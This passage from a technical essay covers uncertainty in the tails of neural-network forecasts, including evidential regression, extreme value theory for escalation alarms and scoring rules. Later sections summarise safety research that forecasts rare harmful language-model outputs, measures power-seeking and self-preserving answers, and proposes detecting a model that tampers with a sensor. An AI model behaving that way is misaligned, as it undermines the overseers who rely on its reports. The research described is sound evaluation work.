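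On the cubic problem, with training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 points, the evidential networks predicted the mean well but did not reproduce the spread. The outputs also varied greatly among 40 networks that were trained on the same 1,000 points and differed only in their random starting weights. These experiments replaced the original penalty with one that rewards spread-out distributions over the mean and variance, so they test the general approach more than the 2020 loss.

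Jürgens and colleagues also proved that a penalty of this kind works like an "uncertainty budget", where λ sets how much epistemic uncertainty the network may distribute over the training points. The right total depends on the data, and λ contains no information about it. They conclude that the uncertainty values are meaningful only relative to one another, so a higher value may mean that one input is less familiar than another. They think this probably explains why evidential methods do well at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which requires only a ranking.

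### Newer repairs and continued use

One repair removes the spare parameter by tying the two evidence counts to each other. Meinert and Lavin, in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (2021), had already questioned how the original method totals its evidence. The penalty uses 2κ + α, but they argued that the total should be κ + 2α because κ and 2α are the numbers of virtual observations. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) sets 2α = κ and drops the penalty. The rationale is that the forecast should approach a normal distribution as the evidence for the mean grows without limit, and the constraint ensures this.

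The paper tested this on a network that reproduces a slow particle-physics calculation, using 1.1 million simulated events. On clean data, the tied version and the original were about equally accurate. Both estimated the aleatoric part well but underestimated the epistemic part. The researchers then added noise to the training data in one narrow range of energies, as might happen where the calculation is numerically unstable. The tied version gave significantly better results than the original. It found the edges of the noisy range but misjudged the amount of noise when the range was very narrow. When the noise instead rose to a sharp peak, an ensemble recovered its profile almost perfectly, while the tied version had trouble near the peak.

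With the tie, the data do determine κ, but through the shape of the errors. Suppose flood damage follows a Student-t with ν = 3. A tied network that fits it correctly must report κ = 3, which represents evidence from three floods, even if the network trained on a million. Natural Posterior Network also ties the counts, but it takes them from the density of training data around the input, so they at least measure how familiar the input is.

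*ELECTRIC* (2026), a method for reconstructing CT scans, describes directly predicted evidence as an operational quantity, to be judged by its calibration, its correlation with error and the quality of the final image. It also offers an alternative that calculates the four parameters with the standard Bayesian update, which combines prior values with the number of observations and their average. This makes the parameters consistent with one another, but the result can be no better than the observation count used in the update.

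Many users have kept the original design. *Probabilistic Dating of Historical Manuscripts via Evidential Deep Regression* (2026) uses the 2020 loss and penalty unchanged, with λ = 0.1. In *EviDep*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use evidential outputs to estimate depression severity from audio and video recordings. They found that predictions with higher epistemic uncertainty tended to have larger errors, and that both kinds of uncertainty generally rose when they degraded the input features. The heuristic defence needs this sort of evidence, which could justify sending such cases to a clinician. However, these findings concern variances and provide little evidence on whether the tail helps. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* is more cautious. It lists several uses of the method in particle physics but leaves it out of its own worked examples, and warns that the epistemic part may not vanish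 even with unlimited data.

### The influence of a large error

Engineers also use Student-t outputs simply to stop bad data from distorting the fit. For this, the network needs no evidence counts; it outputs a centre and a scale, and ν can be a fixed number.

Training changes the centre in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to the residual. Only one term of the Student-t loss contains r:

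[(ν + 1)/2] · log(1 + r²/(νs²))

The derivative of log(1 + r²/(νs²)) is 2r/(νs² + r²), so

influence on the centre = (ν + 1) · r/(νs² + r²)

For small errors this is nearly proportional to r, as with a normal distribution, where the influence is r/s². It reaches a maximum at r = s√ν. Beyond that point the r² term in the denominator dominates, and the influence falls roughly as 1/r. The table compares the two distributions with the Laplace distribution, whose loss grows with the absolute error, using a scale of 1 for all three.

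| Residual | Normal | Laplace | Student-t, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.05 |

Under a Student-t with ν = 4 and s = 1, an error of 100 has a twenty-fifth of the influence of an error of 2. The effect of an error r on the width s is also limited, because the slope of the loss with respect to log s, 1 − (ν + 1)r²/(νs² + r²), can't go below −ν. The slope is −3.8 at an error of 10 and −4.0 at an error of 100. Under a normal distribution, the corresponding slopes are −99 and −9,999, so a single faulty reading can greatly widen the forecast.

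*Maximum Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation* (Nair, Hochgeschwender and Olivares-Mendez, 2022) tested this kind of protection against outliers. It cites earlier statistical work on the Student-t, including a 1989 paper by Lange, Little and Taylor, but uses the Laplace distribution instead. The paper calls the Laplace distribution heavy-tailed, although its tail falls exponentially and so has a tail index of zero. The results therefore support likelihoods that limit the influence of outliers, but the paper didn't test a power-law tail.

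In their first experiment, the data followed a sine wave, and up to half of the points were outliers. With 10 percent outliers, the predictions of the normal network and an ensemble became unreliable, as did the evidential network's uncertainty estimates. The Laplace network did best on both measures. They then repeated the test with indoor and outdoor photographs, adding simulated sensor faults to the training distances. Only the Laplace network's entropy clearly separated the outdoor scenes from the indoor ones, and the evidential network separated them least. Amini and colleagues had used the same two image collections with clean training distances, so their favourable result may depend on clean data.

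The evidential network was very vulnerable even though its main loss is a Student-t, and the penalty is a plausible cause. The penalty pushes κ down with force 2λ|r| and α down with force λ|r|, and both forces grow without limit as |r| grows. An outlier that barely moves the centre can therefore still remove a lot of evidence from familiar inputs, which would make them look more like unfamiliar ones.

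### When the outlier is a real flood

A faulty gauge and a record flood can produce the same residual, and the formula then gives them the same influence. This is a serious drawback for a system meant to catch rare disasters.

Suppose on days with a certain weather pattern, the river peaks near its usual level 95 percent of the time and 10 scale units higher the other 5 percent. A network with a Gaussian output would learn the average, 0.5 units above the usual level. With a Student-t output at ν = 4 and a fixed scale, the predicted centre would rise by only about 0.04 units. The network would treat the floods as noise, although the weather pattern regularly causes them.

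If the network can also adjust ν, the floods have some effect, because the push towards a heavier tail keeps growing with the size of the error, though only logarithmically. The forecast may then show that large errors are possible on such days, which could be enough to trigger a review. But a Student-t is symmetric, so it adds as much probability to an extreme drop in the river as to a flood. The network also has only a handful of floods to learn the tail from.

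The choice of likelihood should therefore depend on what the outliers are. In the depth images, the extreme values came from sensor faults, so it made sense to limit their influence. In flood or insurance-loss data, the extreme values may be the most important observations. After training, an engineer can check which kind were discounted, because the Student-t likelihood gives each training case a weight of (ν + 1)/(νs² + r²). Cases with unusually low weights for their scale had little influence on training, and a hydrologist could review them to separate the broken gauges from the floods.

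## Setting an alarm with extreme value theory

An engineer who doesn't trust the tail of a network's forecast can instead study the score tail, meaning the highest escalation scores among familiar inputs. Any score works as long as higher values mean stranger inputs. The engineer wants to know how often a familiar input would score as high as the new one. If the new score is middling, it's enough to count the familiar inputs that scored that high. Near the top of the sample there are few scores to count, and above the highest there are none, so the engineer has to fit a curve to the largest scores and extend it. The curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and other rare values.

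### Peaks over threshold

Let S be the score of a randomly chosen familiar input and u a high level. The excess is S − u, the amount by which a score passes the level. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem describes what happens to the excesses as u rises. For almost every continuous distribution in a statistics textbook, they approach the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(S − u > y, given S > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

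Here ξ is the tail index and σ is a scale that depends on u. At ξ = 0 the right-hand side becomes exp(−y/σ). More exactly, we can choose σ(u) so that the largest difference between the two sides, over all y ≥ 0, shrinks to zero as u approaches the highest possible score, or infinity if scores have no upper limit.

When ξ is below zero, the curve reaches zero at y = σ/|ξ|, and no score can lie beyond that point. The two parameters ξ and σ describe the whole tail, whatever the shape of the rest of the distribution.

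The usual way to apply the theorem is called peaks over threshold:

1. Run the model on n familiar inputs that it did not see in training, and record the scores.
2. Choose a high level u, such as the 95th percentile, and count the k scores above it.
3. Fit ξ and σ to the k excesses, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed excesses most probable.
4. For a new score s above u, compute p = (k/n) · (1 + ξ(s − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).
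5. Escalate if p is below a cut-off, such as 0.001.

The result p is an exceedance probability, the chance that a familiar input would score higher than s. The theorem gives no rule for choosing u. Setting u low includes ordinary scores that don't follow the curve, while setting it high leaves few excesses to fit.

Suppose an engineer has 10,000 familiar scores and sets u at the 95th percentile, so 500 scores lie above it. The fitted scale is 1, and a new input scores 5 above u. The table shows how p for this input depends on ξ. The last column gives the distance above u at which p falls to 0.001 and the alarm goes off.

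| ξ | Share of excesses above 5 | p | Alarm at |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.0003 | 3.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.031 | 0.0016 | 5.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.0032 | 9.5 |

The system escalates this input if ξ = 0 but not if ξ = 0.2. Even with 500 excesses, the estimate of ξ is somewhat uncertain, and this uncertainty matters more as the cut-off gets stricter. For a cut-off of one in 100,000, the alarm goes off at 8.5 above the level if ξ = 0 and at 22.5 if ξ = 0.2.

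The fit adds little at looser cut-offs. Even at a cut-off of 0.001, ten of the 10,000 scores lie beyond the threshold, so the engineer could set it by counting. A single fitted curve only helps to set the threshold, because p falls steadily as the score rises and so ranks inputs in the same order as the raw score.

### What the fit secures

If the curve is accurate and future familiar inputs resemble past ones, a cut-off of 0.001 raises a false alarm on about one familiar input in a thousand. A system that makes 50,000 routine decisions a day would then trigger about 50 unnecessary reviews. This estimate helps in deciding how many reviewers to hire.

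The fit does not guarantee how many unfamiliar inputs the alarm catches, because no step of the procedure uses them. If unfamiliar inputs get the same scores as familiar ones, the alarm catches one in a thousand of them, and if they all score far higher, it catches them all. The fitted curve is the same in both cases. Wang and Aitchison's small network had low uncertainty even far from its training data, and no tail fit could fix an alarm that used that uncertainty as its score.

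The false alarm rate also depends on assumptions. In *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks*, a survey of uses in wireless communication, Sagar, Subhash and colleagues (2024) warn that most results in the theory assume independent observations, and that the results hold only in the limit, so they may be inaccurate for very small samples. River data fit both assumptions poorly. Ten thousand hourly scores cover about 14 months, and the highest 500 might all come from a handful of storms, which would make the effective sample much smaller than 500. Even if the long-run rate were correct, false alarms would arrive in clusters, with many in one night and then none for weeks.

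### From OpenMax to distances within each class

The best-known early use of these ideas in deep learning is OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2016). It adds an "unknown" label to the classifier's fixed list of classes. For each class, it averages the network's final-layer activations over correctly classified training images and fits an extreme-value distribution to the largest distances from that average. If a new image's activations are extremely far from the averages of its top-ranked classes, OpenMax lowers those classes' activations and moves the difference to "unknown".

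Vignotto and Engelke later found that a related method, the extreme value machine, could fail even on fairly simple tasks. They proposed two replacements based on the idea that a point extremely far from all the training classes is probably abnormal. One uses the generalized Pareto distribution and the other uses the matching distribution for maxima.

*XOOD* (Berglind, Das and colleagues, 2022) records the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer of a network and measures how far they are from their usual values. The method did very well on many image benchmarks. Although the paper's full title includes "extreme value", the method doesn't fit a tail distribution, so its success isn't evidence for tail fitting.

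*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) uses peaks over threshold. Its method, SPADE, lets an existing image classifier abstain. For every training image, SPADE measures the distance to a near neighbour of the same class in the classifier's latent space, the internal representation from which the network makes its decision. It then fits a separate generalized Pareto curve to the large distances in each class, because some classes are more spread out than others. The classifier labels a new image as usual, then SPADE measures the image's distance to the training images with that label and abstains if the distance is too extreme for the class.

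### What SPADE proves

The guarantee concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier choose the wrong label. Suppose an attacker changes a training image of class c by an amount ε, and the classifier now assigns it to class c′. The main assumption is that the latent representation is K-Lipschitz, meaning that a change of ε in the input moves the representation by at most Kε. Two distances matter:

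- A is the distance from class c′ beyond which the classifier abstains.
- D is a distance between the two classes that all but a small fraction τ of pairs exceed.

If the classifier doesn't abstain, the altered image lies within A of a training image of class c′. It also lies within Kε of the original. The original is therefore at most Kε + A from class c′. But with probability at least 1 − τ, that distance is at least D. So either the classifier abstains or

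ε ≥ (D − A)/K

To avoid the alarm, an attacker must make a change at least this large. With D = 0.9 and A = 0.5, the minimum is 0.04 when K = 10 but 0.0004 when K = 1,000, which may be too small to stop anyone. The bound also guarantees nothing unless D exceeds A, so the classes have to be well separated. Atienza and colleagues report that the bound was positive in their experiments.

The paper also claims in its abstract to offer provable protection against unfamiliar inputs, but this guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. The method defines an unfamiliar input as one whose distance is extreme under the fitted curves, and those are the same inputs it rejects. A photograph of an unknown animal that lands in the middle of the "dog" cluster counts as familiar, so the theorem doesn't cover it, even though this is the kind of case an escalation system most needs to catch.

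On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, SPADE came second of five methods at detecting unfamiliar images. The best method used the raw distance to a near neighbour, with no tail fit. At a threshold that caught 95 percent of the unfamiliar images, SPADE also flagged 25 percent of familiar ones when the unfamiliar images showed textures, and 85 percent on the hardest test set. Using the raw distance, the figures were 23 and 84 percent. On adversarial images, SPADE narrowly ranked first by one measure.

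Fitting a separate curve for each class can change how the inputs rank, and here that seems to have hurt performance slightly. Atienza and colleagues suggest that each curve has too little data because it uses only one class's images. The fit did have a practical advantage when they kept only a small part of the training set, since SPADE's performance stayed stable while the raw distance got considerably worse.

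### When errors have an upper limit

The same procedure works on a network's errors instead of its scores, if someone can check its answers on a test set. Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, argue that such errors usually have a bounded tail. When a network approximates a continuous function on a closed, bounded region of inputs, its absolute error is also continuous, because the network itself is continuous. A continuous function on such a region has a maximum, so the errors have a finite upper limit and ξ can't be positive.

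This holds for networks that imitate a fixed calculation. Kumar and colleagues' fusion surrogate is probably an example, provided the growth rate varies continuously over the chosen range of plasmas. It doesn't always hold when the outcome itself is random, as with flood damage that follows a power law. The limit also applies only to inputs inside the chosen region, and even there it may be far above any tolerable error.

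Standard fits often give a positive ξ even when this is impossible. Junike and Oesting's alternative first estimates the upper limit x* from the largest test errors. It then averages over the k errors e that exceed the level u:

ξ ≈ average of log[(x* − e)/(x* − u)]

Each error lies between u and x*, so each fraction is below one and the estimate is always negative.

They tested this on a network that replaces a slow calculation for pricing American put options, which give the holder the right to sell a stock at a fixed price. The network's error is the amount by which it misprices a contract. They drew 100 test sets of 100,000 contracts and applied the method to the 270 largest errors in each. The estimated chance of an error above a third of a cent was 0.26 percent, and the true chance was 0.25 percent. Errors above that threshold exceeded it by an average of only 0.03 cents.

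The estimates were accurate for exceedance probabilities from 0.25 percent down to 0.01 percent, but unreliable below that because the upper limit was uncertain. In a test set of 100,000, a probability of 0.01 percent corresponds to ten errors, so the fit was reliable roughly as far as there were still a few observations to support it. The fit also describes all the contracts together, so a bank could use it to decide whether the network is safe enough to run without review, but not to identify which contract the network has mispriced.

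### Forecasting a whole deployment

A language model can pass every test and still fail in use because it answers far more queries than the testers tried. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses extreme value theory to predict such failures. The method starts from each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a randomly sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with p = 0.0001 can look safe in a test that samples one reply. Much of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest p.

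They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then assume that the upper tail of ψ is exponential, which is the generalized Pareto curve with ξ fixed at zero. Under this assumption, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it to make a forecast.

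This means that −log p for the riskiest query in n shrinks by a constant factor whenever n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has p = 0.000001 and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 0.0001, so that −log p shrinks by a third. Shrinking it by a third twice more gives p = 0.002 for the riskiest in 10,000 and p = 0.017 for the riskiest in 100,000. A model that looked safe in testing would then be likely to give the harmful reply if a user asked the riskiest of those 100,000 queries a hundred times.

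For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the maximum risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the true maximum. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute. Across all settings, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. If the 72 percent figure and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

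The direction of the errors matters for safety, and the tail method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the normal fit. The gap in accuracy was widest when the researchers predicted how many queries would pass a high risk level that no test query had reached. In that case, the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the tail method and 3.3 or more for the normal fit. This is fairly direct evidence that modelling the tail separately helps, although it concerns a population of queries rather than the tail of any one prediction.

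In another experiment, the researchers used 100,000 different system prompts to assign the model roles such as sales or medical assistant. They forecast how likely it would be to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in the predicted maximum probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the normal fit.

The choice of ξ = 0 rests partly on an analogy with how smoothly language models improve during training. In a test on allocating computing power, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they reached. A true ξ just below zero would produce this pattern, but Jones and colleagues did not test that explanation. Their forecasts also reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set, far short of the billions of queries a popular model receives. The method assumes that deployment queries come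 from the same source as the test queries, which is doubtful when attackers adapt. Like the false alarm rate of a fitted threshold, the forecast does not cover new kinds of queries.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, avoid relying on one fixed sentence. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful replies more readily, sample from the copy, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. Rare harmful replies matter because they add up over many samples. One version of the Llama model answered 1.6 percent of a set of harmful queries harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply to each. When it gave 10,000 random replies per query, at least one was harmful for 74 percent of the queries.

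Their results also show that a forecast could be fragile, because harmless-looking paraphrases changed a query's risk by several orders of magnitude, in one case from about one in ten million to 28 percent. Estimates from 30 percent of the paraphrased queries predicted the worst risk among the other 70 percent. But the split was random, so paraphrases of the same question could fall on both sides, and the forecast covered only about twice as many queries as it was based on.

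Another option is to sample the tail instead of extending a curve. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) keeps the prompts that produce the most severe behaviour, generates similar prompts, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand. The researchers used this method to measure how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies, with as few as 200 evaluations. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

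These estimates can inform larger decisions, such as whether people should approve a release or restrict a type of query, but they don't identify individual replies for review. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, which would warn operators before the first visible failure.

### Estimating a tail without sampling it

All these methods need some examples near the tail, or a way to find them. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposes a way to avoid that need. It describes a hypothetical AI engineering assistant and a detector that recognises catastrophic suggestions. It proposes estimating how often the assistant would trigger the detector, even if nobody can find an input that does so.

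The estimate would come from the network's structure. Suppose the detector reacts only when 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 10^(−40). That is too small to measure by sampling, but each feature's frequency is easy to estimate separately.

A simple version works through the network layer by layer. It describes the inputs by a normal distribution, calculates the mean and covariance of the next layer's activations, and replaces their true distribution with a normal one that has the same mean and covariance. At the last layer, it reads off the probability of catastrophe. The proposal identifies two basic flaws in this approach:

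- It forgets how the network computed each value. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the answers match. They always do. But the method treats the two answers as separate coin flips and puts the chance of a match at one half.
- It has to decide what to do with combinations of activations that no input could produce. If it allows them, a network that checks its own consistency can make the estimate badly wrong. If it forbids them, it can only report a risk above zero when some real input causes a catastrophe, and finding out whether one exists may be infeasible.

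Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the activations of language models have heavy tails with large outliers. A method that replaces these activations with normal distributions could miss the events it is meant to measure.

The first tests were on small language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a model would choose a particular rare word fragment. Methods that extrapolated from the activations did better than plain random sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that cause the rare output. Parulekar and Liu later found weaknesses in both approaches for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of exactly zero.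 The best extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because it treated parts of the activations as independent when they weren't. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but the extrapolation method scored better when they penalised underestimates heavily. That penalty may be the right one for decisions about human oversight of a dangerous system.

The Center has since narrowed its goal. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a search for algorithms that use a network's structure to match the accuracy of random sampling in the same computing time. The Center hopes that an algorithm that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit. The Center's later post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, reports an algorithm that beats sampling on average over simple networks with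 random weights. It adds that the Center doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case in which the weights have learned structure, and has spent very little time on realistic inputs.

One part of the agenda, mechanistic anomaly detection, would apply to individual decisions. It would flag an output that looks good for an unusual reason, such as the model tampering with a sensor instead of doing its task. The flag could send that case to a person even if the forecast and all the usual scores looked normal. According to the same post, nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold.

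## Whether a tail can be learned and checked from data

Engineers usually train and compare probabilistic forecasts with a proper scoring rule, a measure of forecast quality whose expected value is best when the forecast is the true distribution. Training by likelihood uses the logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome. Another common choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the squared errors in the forecast probabilities that the outcome would fall below each possible level.

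Even with plenty of data, a good score does not show that a forecast has the right tail index. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that, under any proper scoring rule with finite expected scores, a forecast can have a completely wrong tail index and still score almost exactly as well as the true distribution.

### One part in a million

The proof uses a mixture. Let the true distribution G be normal, and let F be a Student-t with ν = 3 and the same mean and variance. Now consider the forecast

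M = (1 − λ) · G + λ · F, with λ = 0.000001

A draw from M comes from the normal distribution except one time in a million, when it comes from the Student-t. Far enough out, almost all of M's remaining probability comes from the Student-t, so M has a tail index of 1/3, while G has an index of zero. Making λ smaller only moves the point where the heavy tail begins to dominate farther out.

Write S(A; B) for the expected score of forecast A when the outcomes come from B, with lower scores being better. If the outcomes came from M, then M would be the best forecast, so

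S(M; M) ≤ S(G; M)

Outcomes from M come from G with probability 1 − λ and from F with probability λ, so both sides split into two parts:

(1 − λ) · S(M; G) + λ · S(M; F) ≤ (1 − λ) · S(G; G) + λ · S(G; F)

F is the best forecast for outcomes from F, so S(M; F) is at least S(F; F). Putting that in and rearranging gives

S(M; G) − S(G; G) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)] · [S(G; F) − S(F; F)]

The left side is the score penalty for issuing the wrong tail. The last bracket is a fixed number, the penalty for forecasting a normal distribution when the outcomes follow the Student-t. For the logarithmic score, this number is about 0.195, so the penalty for the wrong tail is at most 0.0000002 per forecast.

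The reverse mistake, forecasting a normal distribution when the outcomes come from M, is more dangerous. By the same steps, the expected loss in log-likelihood per forecast is at most λ times the same bracket. Over a million forecasts, the expected total loss is at most 0.2, and a gap of 0.2 corresponds to odds of about 1.2 to 1 in favour of the true distribution.

A Student-t component with a weight of one in a million has little practical effect, because it only doubles the chance of an error beyond six standard deviations, from two in a billion to four in a billion. But the bound scales with λ, so larger components can go undetected in smaller data sets. With 1,000 forecasts, a component with a weight of one in a thousand is just as hard to detect, and it makes such an error nearly a thousand times as likely, at about two in a million.

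No loss function works for the tail index itself. Suppose one did, and use it to compare the answers 0 and 1/3 as λ rises from zero to one. Each answer's expected loss is linear in λ. The answer 0 has the lower expected loss at λ = 0 and 1/3 has the lower at λ = 1, so the two are equal at some λ in between. But the correct answer is 1/3 for every λ above zero, so 1/3 should have the lower expected loss there. Brehmer and Strokorb also show that, under mild conditions, nobody can compute the index from any finite number of quantities that do have such a loss. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that a collection of scoring rules has the same weakness as a single one.

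### What likelihood training can still learn

The theorem applies to classes of forecasts that include mixtures. A network with a Student-t output can't produce M, because a mixture of a normal and a Student-t is not a Student-t. If the outcomes follow a Student-t distribution, the correct ν minimises the expected loss. But the network learns ν mostly from ordinary errors, since those make up nearly all of the data, and the assumed formula then extends the result to distances where there are no data. If the formula is wrong at those distances, the average loss will hardly change. In evidential networks, whose ν settled near 4 on normal noise, a penalty also pulled ν away from the value that fit the data.

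Exceedance probabilities at a fixed level don't have this problem. Whether the river passes 5.5 metres is a yes-or-no outcome, and the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (one or zero) is smallest on average when the forecast equals the true probability. In the earlier river example, the probability of overtopping was about one in a billion under the normal forecast and about one in a thousand under the Student-t. If the Student-t is right, the normal forecast's logarithmic score on this question is worse by an average of about 0.012 per forecast, which is about 60,000 times the bound for the hidden tail.

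Almost all of that penalty comes on days when the levee overtops. Until the first such day, the normal forecast scores slightly better. Estimating a probability of one in a thousand to within about 10 percent takes around 100 overtoppings, or 100,000 forecasts, which is more than 270 years of daily forecasts at a single site. So the level has to be extreme enough to matter but common enough that the data include cases of it. Brehmer and Strokorb argue in their discussion that users rarely need the tail index itself, and that what they do need, such as a high quantile or the average loss beyond it, is easier to score.

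The choice of score also affects what a network learns from limited data. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) studied TabPFN and TabICL, pretrained networks that take a table of examples and output a full predictive distribution for a new row without further training. Standard benchmarks for these models mainly measure the accuracy of the predicted mean, which leaves the rest of the distribution unchecked. Fine-tuning the models with different proper scores changed their performance, and a model tuned on one score was often not the best by that score.

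Landsgesell and colleagues checked interval coverage from 20 to 95 percent, which didn't reach far into the tail, and they caution that similar scores need not mean similar tails. TabPFN outputs a histogram and the newer TabICLv2 outputs a set of quantiles, and neither format determines the tail beyond its last bin or quantile without an extra rule.

### How many extremes a tail index needs

Statisticians can still estimate a tail index if they assume that the power law has already set in within the range of the data. The best-known method for heavy tails is the Hill estimator. It sorts the observations from largest to smallest and averages the logarithms of how far the k largest exceed the next one:

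estimate of ξ = (1/k) · Σ log(Xᵢ / Xₖ₊₁), summed over i = 1 to k

*Adaptive tail index estimation* (Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri, 2025) gives the estimate's standard deviation as ξ/√k when the tail is exactly a power law. The table applies this formula to a true ξ of 1/3. The third column assumes that the largest 5 percent of cases count as extreme, and the last column converts the range within two standard errors of ξ into degrees of freedom.

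| Extremes (k) | Standard error of ξ | Cases needed | Range of ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.105 | 200 | 1.8 to 8.2 |
| 25 | 0.067 | 500 | 2.1 to 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 2,000 | 2.5 to 3.8 |
| 400 | 0.017 | 8,000 | 2.7 to 3.3 |

Estimating a single index for a whole data set is therefore feasible. An escalation system needs much more, because it has to identify which inputs have heavier tails. Suppose the true ν is 3 in one region of inputs and 4 in another. Each region needs 100 extremes, or 2,000 cases, for the difference between the two estimates to equal two standard errors. Even then, a standard test would detect the difference only about half the time.

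Dividing each of a river model's five inputs into low, medium and high gives 243 regions. At 2,000 cases per region, an engineer needs 486,000 cases, or about 1,330 years of daily records. Ten inputs give 59,049 regions, which need 118 million cases. Both figures assume that cases are spread evenly, but in practice the most unusual regions have the fewest. A network can manage with fewer cases by sharing information between regions, but its tail for a rare combination of inputs then comes mostly from more common combinations.

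Choosing k involves the same trade-off as choosing the level for an alarm, and too large a k biases the estimate. For normal data, whose true index is zero, the Hill estimate averages about 0.17 when computed from the largest 5 percent of errors by size, and still averages 0.11 with the largest 1 percent. For a Student-t with ν = 3, the largest 5 percent give about 0.38 instead of the true 0.33. The generalized Pareto fit used for setting alarms can also fit light tails, but its standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√k, which is four times the Hill estimator's at ξ = 1/3.

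Lederer and colleagues propose a rule that chooses k from a short list using only the random part of the error, which they can calculate. The rule works for any heavy-tailed distribution. But the error bound for the ideal k depends on the size of that k, which is unknown, and they conjecture that no general method can remove this dependence without further assumptions.

### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues suggest checking the tail directly. Choose a high level t and collect many forecasts with their outcomes. The occurrence condition concerns how often outcomes pass the level:

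(number of outcomes above t) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t) ≈ 1

The severity condition concerns how far they pass it. For each outcome y above t, calculate its position within the part of the forecast distribution F that lies above t:

z = [F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

If the forecasts get the sizes right, the values of z spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the forecast tails are too light, too many values lie close to 1. A forecaster is tail calibrated when both conditions hold in the limit as t approaches the highest possible outcome. In practice, the checks use a few high levels that some outcomes have exceeded.

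A model can easily pass the severity condition and fail the occurrence condition. For example, it might give floods above 5 metres a tenth of their true probability, but get the relative chances of 5.5 and 6 metres right. Its values of z would then be evenly spread, but its occurrence ratio would be ten.

Allen and colleagues' "misinformed forecaster" shows the opposite failure. Suppose each day has its own scale, drawn at random, and the river's rise follows an exponential distribution with that scale. The misinformed forecaster also issues an exponential distribution every day, but draws its scale independently from the same source, as if someone had shuffled a good forecaster's predictions among the days. Its average forecast probability is correct at every level, so it passes the occurrence condition. But large floods mostly happen on days with a large true scale, when the forecaster's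 scale is usually ordinary, so nearly all the values of z move towards 1 as t rises. An escalation system built on this forecaster would send people about the right number of cases, but choose them at random.

A forecaster can pass both conditions without being useful for escalation. In another of their examples, one forecaster knows each day's scale and issues the correct exponential distribution, which has a tail index ξ of zero. Another has no information about the day and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is heavy-tailed, with ξ = 1/4. Both are tail calibrated. Because each forecaster's ξ is the same every day, a trigger based on it couldn't separate one day from another, although the informed forecaster's exceedance probabilities would identify the dangerous days.

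Detecting the uninformed forecaster requires checking tail calibration within groups of similar inputs. Allen and colleagues did this with three groups and a million simulated cases. Real data sets rarely contain enough extreme outcomes to check many such groups.

### Rain in Europe and wind in Britain

Allen and colleagues also tested real day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe, using about 81,500 pairs of forecasts and outcomes. The forecasts were based on a weather model run 51 times, whose raw output gives zero probability to rain heavier than in the wettest run. Two statistical corrections each turned this output into a smooth distribution. One used a logistic distribution, which has a tail index of zero, and the other used a generalized extreme value distribution, which can have a heavy tail.

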